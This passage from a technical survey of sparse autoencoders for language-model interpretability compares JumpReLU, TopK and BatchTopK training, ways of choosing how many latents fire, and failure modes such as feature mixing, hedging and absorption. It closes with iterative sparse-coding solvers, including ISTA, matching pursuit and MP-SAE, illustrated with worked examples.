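Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK, using dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU consistently beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. Raters found all three similarly interpretable, and the researchers called JumpReLU "a mild improvement". JumpReLU and TopK produced more dense latents than Gated. At most 0.06% of the latents fired on over 10% of tokens, but that is nearly 80 latents. That many would contribute about eight active latents to an average token, a noticeable part of a code with an L0 below 100.

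Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK outperformed both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it outperformed TopK and reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but it preserved the language model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at the lowest L0, 16.

All three newer rules clearly improve on ReLU with L1 by these measures. The differences among the three are weak grounds for a general ranking, because they are small, they change with the model and metric, and each paper reporting them introduced one of the rules.

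### What released suites use

Recent open suites have nevertheless tended toward JumpReLU, partly because its loss is easy to extend. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In its technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they chose JumpReLU because it had performed slightly better in earlier comparisons and because it let them control how often latents fire.

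Bussmann and colleagues had objected that JumpReLU requires an expensive search over $\lambda$ to reach a desired L0. Gemma Scope 2 instead builds the target $L^\star$ into the penalty:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\|z\|_0-L^\star\big)^2 .$$

Most of its models have targets between 10 and 150. A second penalty applies to latents that fire too often. The straight-through estimator makes this possible because a latent's firing frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch. The JumpReLU paper had already suggested changing the loss to reduce dense latents, and noted that it was hard to see how to do the same with TopK.

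If training applies the squared penalty to each activation separately, as the formula is written, it discourages the variation between tokens that distinguishes JumpReLU from TopK. For example, two tokens with 50 and 150 active latents meet a target of 100 on average, but each incurs a penalty of $50\lambda$.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, also chose JumpReLU for their suite on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with L0 targets of 80 and 160. As reasons, they cite the earlier comparisons with Gated and TopK, the performance of the first Gemma Scope, and JumpReLU's ability to vary the number of active latents per token. Their choice therefore adds little independent evidence that JumpReLU is better.

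BatchTopK is still used for research models. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every sparse autoencoder in its experiments and switches to a fixed threshold for inference. BatchTopK is the simpler option for getting a particular average L0 without tuning a penalty. JumpReLU is better when latents need individual thresholds or the loss has to limit how often each one fires.

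## Setting how many latents fire

Papers usually report results at several L0 values and treat the choice as a trade-off between better reconstruction at higher L0 and simpler codes at lower L0.

L0 is also an assumption about the network. If 16 of 32,768 latents fire on a typical token, the average latent fires on one token in 2,048. At an L0 of 200, it fires on one in 164. Either figure could be wrong for a given model. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an L0 below the true value changes the atoms as well as dropping features from the code.

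### Too few active latents

Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur together with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. One with an L0 of 1.8 (BatchTopK allows fractional averages) did not, even though training started from the correct dictionary. The atoms for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component along feature 0. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent while the others were present, this component was negative.

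A case with two perpendicular features of strength 1 explains why. Suppose that only one latent may fire per input. Latent 2 has the atom $f_2$, and latent 1 has an atom tilted from $f_1$ towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$. If only $f_1$ is active, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. If both are active, latent 1 responds more strongly than latent 2, and the error is $1-\sin 2\theta$. Inputs with only $f_2$ cause no error. With probabilities $p_1$ for $f_1$ alone and $p_{12}$ for both, the expected squared error is

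$$p_1 \sin^2\theta + p_{12}\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

The slope of the error at $\theta=0$, where the atom is correct, is $-2p_{12}$, so a small tilt lowers the error if the two features ever occur together. With $p_1=p_{12}=0.4$, the best angle is about 32 degrees, where the error is 0.15, compared with 0.40 at $\theta=0$.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK autoencoders with any number of perpendicular features. If we tilt atom $i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ towards feature $j$, the squared error falls by about $2\epsilon$ times the product of the two features' strengths whenever latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is active but the limit stops latent $j$ from firing. In all other cases the error rises by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$, which is negligible for small $\epsilon$. So the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, and gradient descent moves away from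 it.

This argument only produces positive mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute negative mixtures to a change of sign in the same formula, but the sign can't change because the strengths are assumed to be positive. The decoder's offset, which the proof leaves out, is a more likely source. When the code omits a feature, the offset can supply the feature's average amount. If the feature is rarer than usual when latent $i$ fires, that average is too high, and a negative component in atom $i$ corrects the excess.

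The larger experiment has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing probabilities that fall from 0.345 to 0.05. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, though probabilities that fall linearly between these values add up to 9.9. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, some atoms mixed features but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every atom mixed features, and the atoms for the most frequent features were the worst.

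Starting with L0 too low also leaves lasting errors in the dictionary. The final dictionary was correct when L0 fell from 20 to 11 over most of training, but many atoms were still wrong at the end when it rose from 2 to 11. Anthropic's recipe raises $\lambda$ from zero during training, so L0 approaches its final value from above, which is safer.

### Ranking methods by reconstruction

Sparsity–reconstruction plots show each method's error against its L0, and readers judge the method with the lowest curve to be the best. Early comparisons of Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders relied heavily on these plots.

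Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a perfect dictionary with a trained one. They built an autoencoder from the 50 true features, limited it to an L0 of 5, and ran it on 100,000 synthetic activations. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while a trained autoencoder with the same L0 but the wrong features had an error of 2.73. When they varied L0, the trained autoencoder had lower error than the true one at values below 11. In that range, comparing reconstruction error at the same L0 would rank a training method that found exactly the right features below one that learned the wrong ones.

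Some of this gap may come from the offsets rather than from mixing. The true autoencoder had an offset of zero, while the trained one could use its offset to supply the average of the features it left out. A fairer test would fit the offset for both. The proof doesn't depend on the offsets, since neither dictionary in it has one, but the size of the effect might.

On a real model nobody knows whether L0 is below the true value, so a lower error at the same L0 could come from better features or from latents that mix features in ways that reduce error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses a controller that tracks a smoothed average of L0 during training and adjusts $\lambda$ until L0 reaches a target. This makes comparisons between L1, JumpReLU and TopK fairer, but if the target is too low, training still favors mixing features in all three.

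### Estimating L0 from the decoder

Since mixed atoms share components, they should overlap more than clean ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turn this into a procedure:

1. Train several autoencoders that differ only in L0.
2. For each one, compute the average overlap between its unit-length atoms,
$$c = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} |d_i^\top d_j| .$$
3. Choose the L0 with the lowest $c$. If the curve is flat, choose the point just before it rises steeply towards low L0.

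If two otherwise perpendicular atoms contain shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same extra feature, their overlap is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. In the 50-feature model, $c$ was lowest at the true L0.

An earlier version of the paper used a decoder projection score instead. The score is computed by projecting a batch of activations onto every atom, sorting the projections by size, and taking the value at a fixed rank $N$ per activation, with $N$ near half the number of latents. Most features are absent from any given activation, so projections onto clean atoms should cluster around zero. Mixing features within atoms spreads the projections out in both directions, which raises the value at that rank. The estimated L0 is the one with the lowest score.

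The real models were Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Each BatchTopK autoencoder had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. On Llama, the overlap had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose steeply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that. In both cases, the steep part began at an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only a few latents (here 16), also worked best on average near an L0 of 200 across more than 100 classification tasks.

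On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the projection score for BatchTopK was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every rank tested. For JumpReLU, the curve bent at about the same L0 but had a clear minimum there only when the rank was near half the number of latents. The overlap score gave estimates of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most open autoencoders with a reported L0 have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. Most L0 targets in the Qwen3 and Gemma Scope 2 suites are also below these estimates, although the best value for one layer of one model may not apply to others.

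The agreement with probing is the best evidence for the scores, because probing uses labels and the scores don't. The overlap score can reveal widespread mixing, but it may miss mixing confined to a small group of atoms because it averages over all pairs. If a tenth of the atoms share an unwanted feature, only 1% of pairs are affected. With $\gamma=0.3$ in each of those atoms, the average rises by less than 0.001, compared with about 0.029 for random directions in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the score mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, especially for models of biological or chemical data, where labelled tests may not exist.

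They also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training, changing it every 100 steps based on the slope of the score. This worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, partly because the score reacts slowly to a change in L0 and the search can easily overshoot.

### Where JumpReLU settles

With JumpReLU, the toy model gave a simpler clue. Across a wide range of penalty weights, L0 stayed close to 11.

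The threshold rule from the previous sections may explain this. Under a count penalty with perpendicular atoms, a latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. If a feature has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same code, so L0 stays constant as $\lambda$ rises eighty-fold from 0.005 to 0.405. This plateau requires a gap between the pre-activations of absent and present features, which weak features and interference may fill in a language model.

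A plateau in L0 as $\lambda$ varies would be useful evidence, but its absence wouldn't mean much. Training towards a fixed L0 target, as Gemma Scope 2 does, hides any plateau. On Gemma, probing results at high L0 fell less for JumpReLU autoencoders than for BatchTopK ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that separate thresholds help each latent stay near its own best firing rate.

### Too few latents in the dictionary

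Mixing can also occur when L0 is right but the dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this with a single latent and two perpendicular features. $f_1$ is active on 25% of inputs. $f_2$ is active only when $f_1$ is, on a fifth of those inputs. Ideally the latent would represent only $f_1$, but it mixes in $f_2$ as well.

The error formula for two features applies here too, with $p_1=0.20$ and $p_{12}=0.05$. The error is lowest at a tilt of 13 degrees, where the $f_2$ component is 24% as large as the $f_1$ component, close to the ratio of about a quarter in the trained latent. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging". A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent it, because the mixed latent fires exactly as often as a latent for $f_1$ alone.

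If $f_2$ can also occur alone, the mixed latent may fire on those inputs too, and the penalty can help prevent the mixing. With weakly correlated features, hedging occurred at $\lambda=0.0005$ but not at $\lambda=0.05$. With independent features, the atom showed no mixing, but the decoder's offset included $f_2$ at strength 0.2, its average. Features that tended not to occur together produced a negative component, which fits the explanation that negative mixtures come from the offset.

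To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old atoms had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, they should lose those parts. The researchers therefore measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones and subtracted the same figure for random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the result was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a single new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link such files.

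L0 mattered much less than width in this test, although very low values increased hedging with BatchTopK. The apparent conflict with *Sparse but Wrong* comes from the two tests measuring different things. Adding latents reveals features that previously had no latent, but it reveals little about the mixing that a low L0 produces between features that already have latents.

### Sparse codes for hierarchical features

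A larger dictionary makes a different failure, feature absorption, more likely. The word "short" starts with S, so an ideal code for it has one latent for "short" and one for "starts with S". But "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the atom for "short" can include both directions, and the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive. The reconstruction is equally good, with one active latent instead of two. The term "feature absorption" comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024).

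Absorption occurred in an experiment with four features and four latents, where the dictionary was large enough to give each feature its own latent. When all features were independent, an L1-trained autoencoder recovered them. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two feature directions. Absorption can also benefit a TopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty, because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

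In an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, a latent that detected words beginning with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short". Instead, a latent specific to that word fired. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. When the researchers removed the S direction from this atom, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

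Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Anyone using a latent as a detector, for example for biased or deceptive behaviour, could therefore miss cases that look just like the ones it catches. The following table separates the three failures:

| Cause | Effect | Made worse by |
|---|---|---|
| Too few active latents | Atoms mix features that occur together | A lower L0 |
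| Too narrow a dictionary | Atoms take in parts of correlated features that have no latent | Fewer latents |
| Preference for sparser codes when features are hierarchical | General latents miss cases that specific latents cover | More latents |

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by changing the reconstruction loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and choose a series of sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, the last of which is the full dictionary. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

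$$\sum_{r=1}^{n} \tfrac12\big\|x - b_d - \textstyle\sum_{i\le m_r} z_i d_i\big\|_2^2 .$$

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the one for "short" is outside it, with both features at strength 1. If the general latent fires on "short", the inner reconstruction misses only one feature and has a squared error of 1. If the general latent doesn't fire, the error is 2, so absorption now increases the loss each time the word appears. Common features reduce the inner error most, so they tend to end up in the small groups without anyone having to label them as general.

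On synthetic features arranged in a tree, a standard autoencoder's general latents did not fire when more specific ones did, while the Matryoshka version recovered the features almost exactly. Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In a standard dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

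Matryoshka loses some accuracy and takes modestly longer to train. At an L0 of about 380 in *ClasSAE* (2026), it left 3.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for BatchTopK. Only 38% of Matryoshka's latents ever fired on the validation data, compared with 71% of BatchTopK's.

Hedging is a less obvious drawback. The smallest group is effectively a very narrow autoencoder, so its latents mix in parts of features that belong to later groups. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed this with one general feature and three specific features that occurred only when the general one did. Hedging added positive amounts of the specific features to the general latent's encoder weights, while absorption in a standard autoencoder added negative amounts. When they gave the inner reconstruction a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled.

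On Gemma 2 2B they used five nested groups and gave each a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, worked better on several measures than equal weights or no nesting. Higher weights for the inner groups scored better on one measure of removing unwanted concepts, a result they couldn't explain. They also show that a single weight can't always balance both effects for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that even with nesting, the useful features may differ between training runs and between sparsity levels.

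### Other rules for choosing L0

One alternative, minimum description length, is to choose the autoencoder that gives the shortest description of the data. A dense code takes many bits to write down, while a very sparse one leaves a large error. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey apply this principle in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose L0 for a fixed dictionary size, because it only compares autoencoders that reconstruct the data about equally well.

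Description length can also favour absorption. In the four-feature toy model, the general feature is active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. If each latent is encoded separately, recording which of the two fire takes at least 1.10 bits per input with the correct latents. With absorption it takes at least 1.01 bits, because the general latent fires on only 20% of inputs. An encoding that exploits the hierarchy needs 0.99 bits in either case, so it would favour neither dictionary.

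A rule by Lee and colleagues chooses the number of latents separately for each activation. If the atoms are almost perpendicular, the squared length of an activation should be close to the sum of its squared coefficients, so the rule adds latents until the two match. In the *ClasSAE* comparison, a version of this rule gave an L0 of 1,184, about three times the value set for the other methods. It explained 99.1% of the variance, but a code that dense is hard to inspect by hand. The rule also treats the whole activation as made of sparse features, even if part of it is dense.

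*Beyond the Hard Budget* uses interpretability directly to choose the weight of an extra penalty. Among the weights at which the model reconstructs at least as well as it does without the penalty, it picks the one with the highest monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the inputs that activate a latent are to one another. Using this rule to choose L0 would have the same flaw as using sparsity–reconstruction plots, because the reconstruction requirement could exclude the correct dictionary.

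### Whether there is one true L0

The true L0 is known in a toy model, but in a language model it depends on what counts as a feature. The activation for the token "Canada" might contain "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", or a single feature for Canada that implies all four. The right L0 also depends on dictionary size. In the 50-feature model, a dictionary of only the 25 most frequent features would need an L0 of about 6.8, using the stated probabilities. An L0 estimate of 200 for 32,768 latents therefore shouldn't be read as a fixed property of Gemma.

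Different latents may also need different L0 values. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma's layer 12, most projections onto the atoms were closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group was very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this to mean that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. The first-letter tests on Gemma Scope autoencoders gave much lower optima, 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Those tests used one latent per letter, while the probing results that peaked near 200 used 16 latents per task. The best L0 also differed between letters, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues advise against inferring a general optimum from these first-letter results.

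The toy features are also perpendicular, which real features can't all be, and overlap limits how many active features any method can reliably separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem by Donoho and Elad that guarantees a unique sparse code if the number of active atoms is below $\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between two atoms. For $\mu=0.05$ the limit is about 10. They also cite a later result by Wu and Yu, under which the correct dictionary can remain a local optimum up to a constant multiple of $1/\mu^2$, which is 400 in this example. An L0 of 200 is far above the first limit but might be within the second, depending on the constant. Neither result rules out recovery at that L0, but the clean recovery in the toy experiments doesn't show that such dense codes can be recovered when atoms overlap.

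Finally, the number of active features varies between tokens, so a method that gives every token the same number of latents can still mix features, even when that number matches the average. In the five-feature model, 32% of inputs would contain more than two active features if the features were independent. Plain TopK with $k=2$, the correct average, would have to leave out at least one feature on each of these inputs, so some pressure to mix features would remain. Removing that pressure completely would require $k=5$, which imposes no sparsity in a dictionary of five latents.

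## Solving for each code by iteration

Once the dictionary is fixed, an encoder computes each activation's code in one pass. The older approach starts from a guess, compares the reconstruction with the activation, and corrects the code, repeating until the code stops changing. Finding the best code with at most $k$ atoms is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every dictionary. Practical solvers either replace the limit on atoms with an L1 penalty or choose atoms one at a time.

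### Three atoms in a plane

A small example lets us follow the solvers by hand. Take three atoms of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\ 0.866),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.866).$$

Each pair of atoms has an inner product of $-0.5$. The activation is $x=(0,\ 1.732)$, which equals $d_1+2d_2$, so its code is $(1,2,0)$. The atoms sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients doesn't change the reconstruction. If coefficients can't be negative, $(1,2,0)$ is the only exact code with two atoms. If they can, $(0,1,-1)$ also reconstructs $x$ exactly with two atoms.

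The inner products of $x$ with the atoms are $0$, $1.5$ and $-1.5$. Atom 1 has strength 1, but its inner product is zero because atom 2's contribution cancels its own. An encoder that thresholds these three numbers misses atom 1 at any threshold.

### Gradient steps followed by a threshold

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimises the L1 loss. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, present it as a standard way to infer the code of a single activation. It usually starts from $z=0$ and repeats one update, here in its non-negative form:

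$$z \leftarrow \max\big(z+\eta D^\top(x-Dz)-\eta\lambda,\ 0\big).$$

The middle term is a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error. It raises the coefficients of atoms that point along the residual $x-Dz$, the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. The rest of the update is soft thresholding. If $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, the loss never increases.

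In the example $L=1.5$, so we can use $\eta=2/3$. With $\lambda=0.3$, the first step gives $(0,\,0.8,\,0)$. This step is a ReLU encoder with weights $\eta D^\top$ and offsets $-\eta\lambda$, and it misses atom 1. But subtracting $0.8\,d_2$ from the activation leaves a residual whose inner product with atom 1 is 0.4, which exceeds $\lambda$, so atom 1 becomes active at the second step. The code then converges to $(0.4,\,1.4,\,0)$, and the remaining error falls by a third at each step.

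Both coefficients end up 0.6 too small, which is twice $\lambda$. Because the atoms partly cancel, reducing one coefficient also reduces the need for the other, and the shrinkage compounds. For $\lambda\ge0.5$, the coefficient of atom 1 is zero.

ISTA needs small steps when the dictionary is wide. The eigenvalues of $D^\top D$ add up to $m$ and at most $d$ of them are non-zero, so the largest, $L$, is at least $m/d$. With 32,768 atoms in 768 dimensions, the step size $\eta$ can't exceed about 0.023. After $t$ steps from zero, the standard bound on the excess loss is $L\|z^\star\|_2^2/(2t)$, where $z^\star$ is the best code.

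FISTA, the accelerated version that Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, takes each gradient step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. This momentum adds almost no computation and improves the bound to $2L\|z^\star\|_2^2/(t+1)^2$. If $L$ is 43 and the code has 16 coefficients of size 1, guaranteeing an excess loss below 0.1 takes about 3,400 steps with ISTA and about 120 with FISTA. These are worst cases, and real runs often need far fewer steps.

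Both algorithms are guaranteed to reach the lowest L1 loss, but whether the code has the right atoms depends on the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a standard sufficient condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires that multiplying by $D$ nearly preserves the length of every code with up to $2k$ non-zero coefficients. Two different $k$-sparse codes then can't produce the same activation. The three-atom dictionary doesn't meet this condition for $k=2$, because $(1,2,0)$ and $(0,1,-1)$ have the same reconstruction. The code is unique in this example only because negative coefficients aren't allowed.

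### Latents that inhibit one another

Rozell and colleagues designed the locally competitive algorithm in 2008 as a circuit of interacting units. Each latent has an internal state $u_i$, and its coefficient is the part of that state above the threshold:

$$\tau\,\frac{du_i}{dt}=d_i^\top x-u_i-\sum_{j\ne i}(d_i^\top d_j)\,z_j,\qquad z_i=\max(u_i-\lambda,\,0).$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how fast the states change. An active latent inhibits others in proportion to how much their atoms overlap with its own, and excites those whose overlap is negative. Whenever the states stop changing, they satisfy the condition for the L1 minimum with overlapping atoms, so the resulting code is optimal. In the example, atom 2 raises the state of atom 1 from 0 to 0.7, which gives the coefficient 0.4 that ISTA also finds.

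Only active latents send signals, so a step takes little compute if the overlaps are already in memory. With 16 active latents out of 32,768, a step needs about half a million multiplications, compared with 25 million for an encoder pass. But the table of overlaps has over a billion entries, and it grows with the square of the dictionary size. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar competition in an autoencoder without an encoder, though its latents carry probabilities instead of strengths.

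### Choosing one atom at a time

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, doesn't use a penalty. It starts with the residual $r=x$ and repeats three operations:

1. Find the atom $d_j$ with the largest inner product with $r$.
2. Add $a=d_j^\top r$ to its coefficient.
3. Replace $r$ with $r-a\,d_j$.

The non-negative version considers only positive inner products and stops when there are none. The signed version chooses the inner product with the largest absolute value. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses the signed version on whole batches and builds its dictionary from activations.

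After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, because

$$d_j^\top(r-a\,d_j)=a-a\,\|d_j\|_2^2=0 .$$

By Pythagoras, the squared error falls by exactly $a^2$. But the residual needn't stay perpendicular to atoms chosen earlier. In the example, the algorithm first picks atom 2 with 1.5, then atom 1 with 0.75. The residual is now $(0,\ 0.433)$, a quarter of the original activation, so the same two choices follow at a quarter of the size. The coefficients are geometric series that converge to the true code:

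$$1.5\,\big(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots\big)=2,\qquad 0.75\,\big(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots\big)=1 .$$

If the iteration stops after two steps, the code is $(0.75,\,1.5,\,0)$. Both nonzero coefficients are 25% too small, so a method can underestimate coefficients even without a penalty.

Orthogonal matching pursuit removes this error by using least squares to refit all the chosen coefficients after each selection. In the example, it reaches $(1,2,0)$ in two steps. Each refit involves only a few atoms, but the matrix factorisations usually used to compute it run poorly on graphics processors.

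Gradient pursuit replaces the exact refit with a single gradient step. The inner products of the residual with the chosen atoms, which the selection step has already computed, form the direction $g$ in which to change their coefficients. The best step size is

$$\alpha=\frac{c^\top r}{c^\top c},\qquad c=Dg,$$

after which the algorithm sets any negative coefficients to zero. With only two atoms in play it makes the same moves as matching pursuit, since the residual is always perpendicular to one of them. With more atoms, it adjusts several coefficients at once.

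Comparing the residual with every atom takes about as much computation as one encoder pass, so the table below gives computation in encoder passes.

| Algorithm | Work per activation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| ISTA | About 1 pass per step, often many steps | Reaches the lowest L1 loss; excess falls as $1/t$ |
| FISTA | Same per step, usually fewer steps | Same minimum; excess falls as $1/t^2$ |
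| Locally competitive algorithm | 1 pass, then cheap steps with stored overlaps | Every resting point minimises the L1 loss |
| Matching pursuit | 1 pass per step | Error falls at every step; the signed version converges to the best reconstruction |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 1 pass and a small refit per atom | Finds the right atoms if overlaps are small enough |
| Gradient pursuit | Slightly over 1 pass per step | The gradient step lowers the error, but setting negatives to zero may raise it |

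### When the greedy choice is wrong

How small do the overlaps have to be? Suppose $k$ atoms are active, the largest coefficient is 1, and no two atoms have an inner product above $\mu$ in size. The strongest atom's inner product with the activation is at least $1-(k-1)\mu$, because each of the others can cancel at most $\mu$. An inactive atom reaches at most $k\mu$. The first choice is therefore correct if

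$$1-(k-1)\mu>k\mu,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

The new residual is again a combination of the same $k$ atoms, so the argument applies at every step, and orthogonal matching pursuit finds the exact code in $k$ steps, as Tropp proved in 2004. The limit on $k$ is the same as Donoho and Elad's limit for a unique sparse code.

Above the limit, greedy selection can fail in two ways. The first is that it chooses the right atoms but gives them the wrong strengths. Suppose two atoms have an inner product of 0.9 and are both active at strength 1. Matching pursuit assigns 1.9 to one of them and then 0.19 to the other. The non-negative version stops there, because correcting the first coefficient would mean subtracting from it. The squared reconstruction error is only 4% of the input's squared length, but one coefficient is ten times the other when they should be equal. Orthogonal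 matching pursuit recovers the correct strengths, $(1,1)$.

Refitting doesn't help as much when the first atom is wrong. Suppose the activation is $(1,1,0)$, the sum of the atoms $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the dictionary also contains $(0.6,\,0.6,\,0.529)$, which overlaps with both. The activation's inner product with this extra atom is 1.2, compared with 1 for each correct atom. Matching pursuit therefore picks the extra atom first, and the non-negative version ends with the code $(0.28,\,0.28,\,1.2)$ and 20% of the squared length unexplained. Orthogonal matching pursuit also picks the extra atom first, so it can't find the correct pair if it is limited to two atoms. If it is allowed three, it recovers the correct code because the refit reduces the extra atom's coefficient to zero. Using an L1 penalty works better here because all the coefficients are fitted together. At $\lambda=0.1$,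 the resulting code is about $(0.86,\,0.86,\,0.07)$.

The limit also assumes the worst possible arrangement of overlaps. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Peotta and Vandergheynst that matching pursuit still finds the right components when strong overlaps occur only within small groups of atoms.

### Turning a solver into layers

ISTA's update can also be written as

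$$z\leftarrow\max(Wx+Sz-\theta,\ 0),\qquad W=\eta D^\top,\quad S=I-\eta D^\top D,\quad \theta=\eta\lambda .$$

Each iteration looks like a neural network layer that receives the activation again. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of iterations and trained $W$, $S$ and $\theta$ so that a few layers would output nearly the code a full solver finds. They called this learned ISTA, or LISTA. With one layer it is an ordinary ReLU encoder, and further layers adjust each latent using the values of the others.

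Later work proved that unrolled versions of ISTA can converge linearly, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per layer. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), also by Costa, Fel and colleagues, notes that no optimisation algorithm guarantees linear convergence for sparse coding in general. However, LISTA loses ISTA's convergence guarantee for arbitrary inputs because its parameters depend on the training data. The original LISTA is also very large for a language-model dictionary. With 32,768 latents, $S$ has over a billion entries, about 43 times as many as the encoder matrix of a 768-dimensional sparse autoencoder.

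The matching pursuit sparse autoencoder (MP-SAE) unrolls the greedy algorithm instead. It subtracts the decoder's offset from the activation, then runs the three operations of matching pursuit for a set number of steps or until the residual is small enough. Training then adjusts the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error. MP-SAE uses the same atoms for selection and reconstruction, so it has no separate encoder matrix.

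*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested it on features arranged in a tree, with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. A child could be active only when its parent was, and at most one child per parent could be active at a time. The average activation had 1.36 active features. Parents and children were perpendicular, and the experimenters varied the correlation between siblings.

At sibling correlations of 0 and 0.3, MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed feature absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders sometimes avoided absorption but introduced negative correlations between siblings. At 0.6, MP-SAE recovered the correlations only partly. At 0.9, every method got worse, and MP-SAE kept parents and children separate but lost the similarity between siblings.

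The comparison gave MP-SAE some advantages. The other autoencoders had to match an average L0 of 1.36, while MP-SAE could continue until the residual's length fell below 0.05 or its set of active latents stopped changing. That stopping rule suits data without noise, where the correct code leaves no residual. In a language model, sparse features may never explain all of the residual.

### Results on images and text

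The vision tests used four pretrained models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT) and dictionaries with 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. For DINOv2, training covered about 17 billion image-patch activations. MP-SAE explained more variance than the other autoencoders at a similar L0 on all four models, though the paper shows the margins only as curves. Each setting had one training run, so random variation between runs is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* showed that better reconstruction at the same L0 is weak evidence for better features.

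The atoms in MP-SAE's dictionaries overlapped more overall than those in the other dictionaries, but the atoms it used together overlapped less. Each step removes the part of the input that the chosen atom explains, so a near-duplicate of that atom has little left to match. MP-SAE can therefore keep similar atoms in its dictionary without using them together. The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories.

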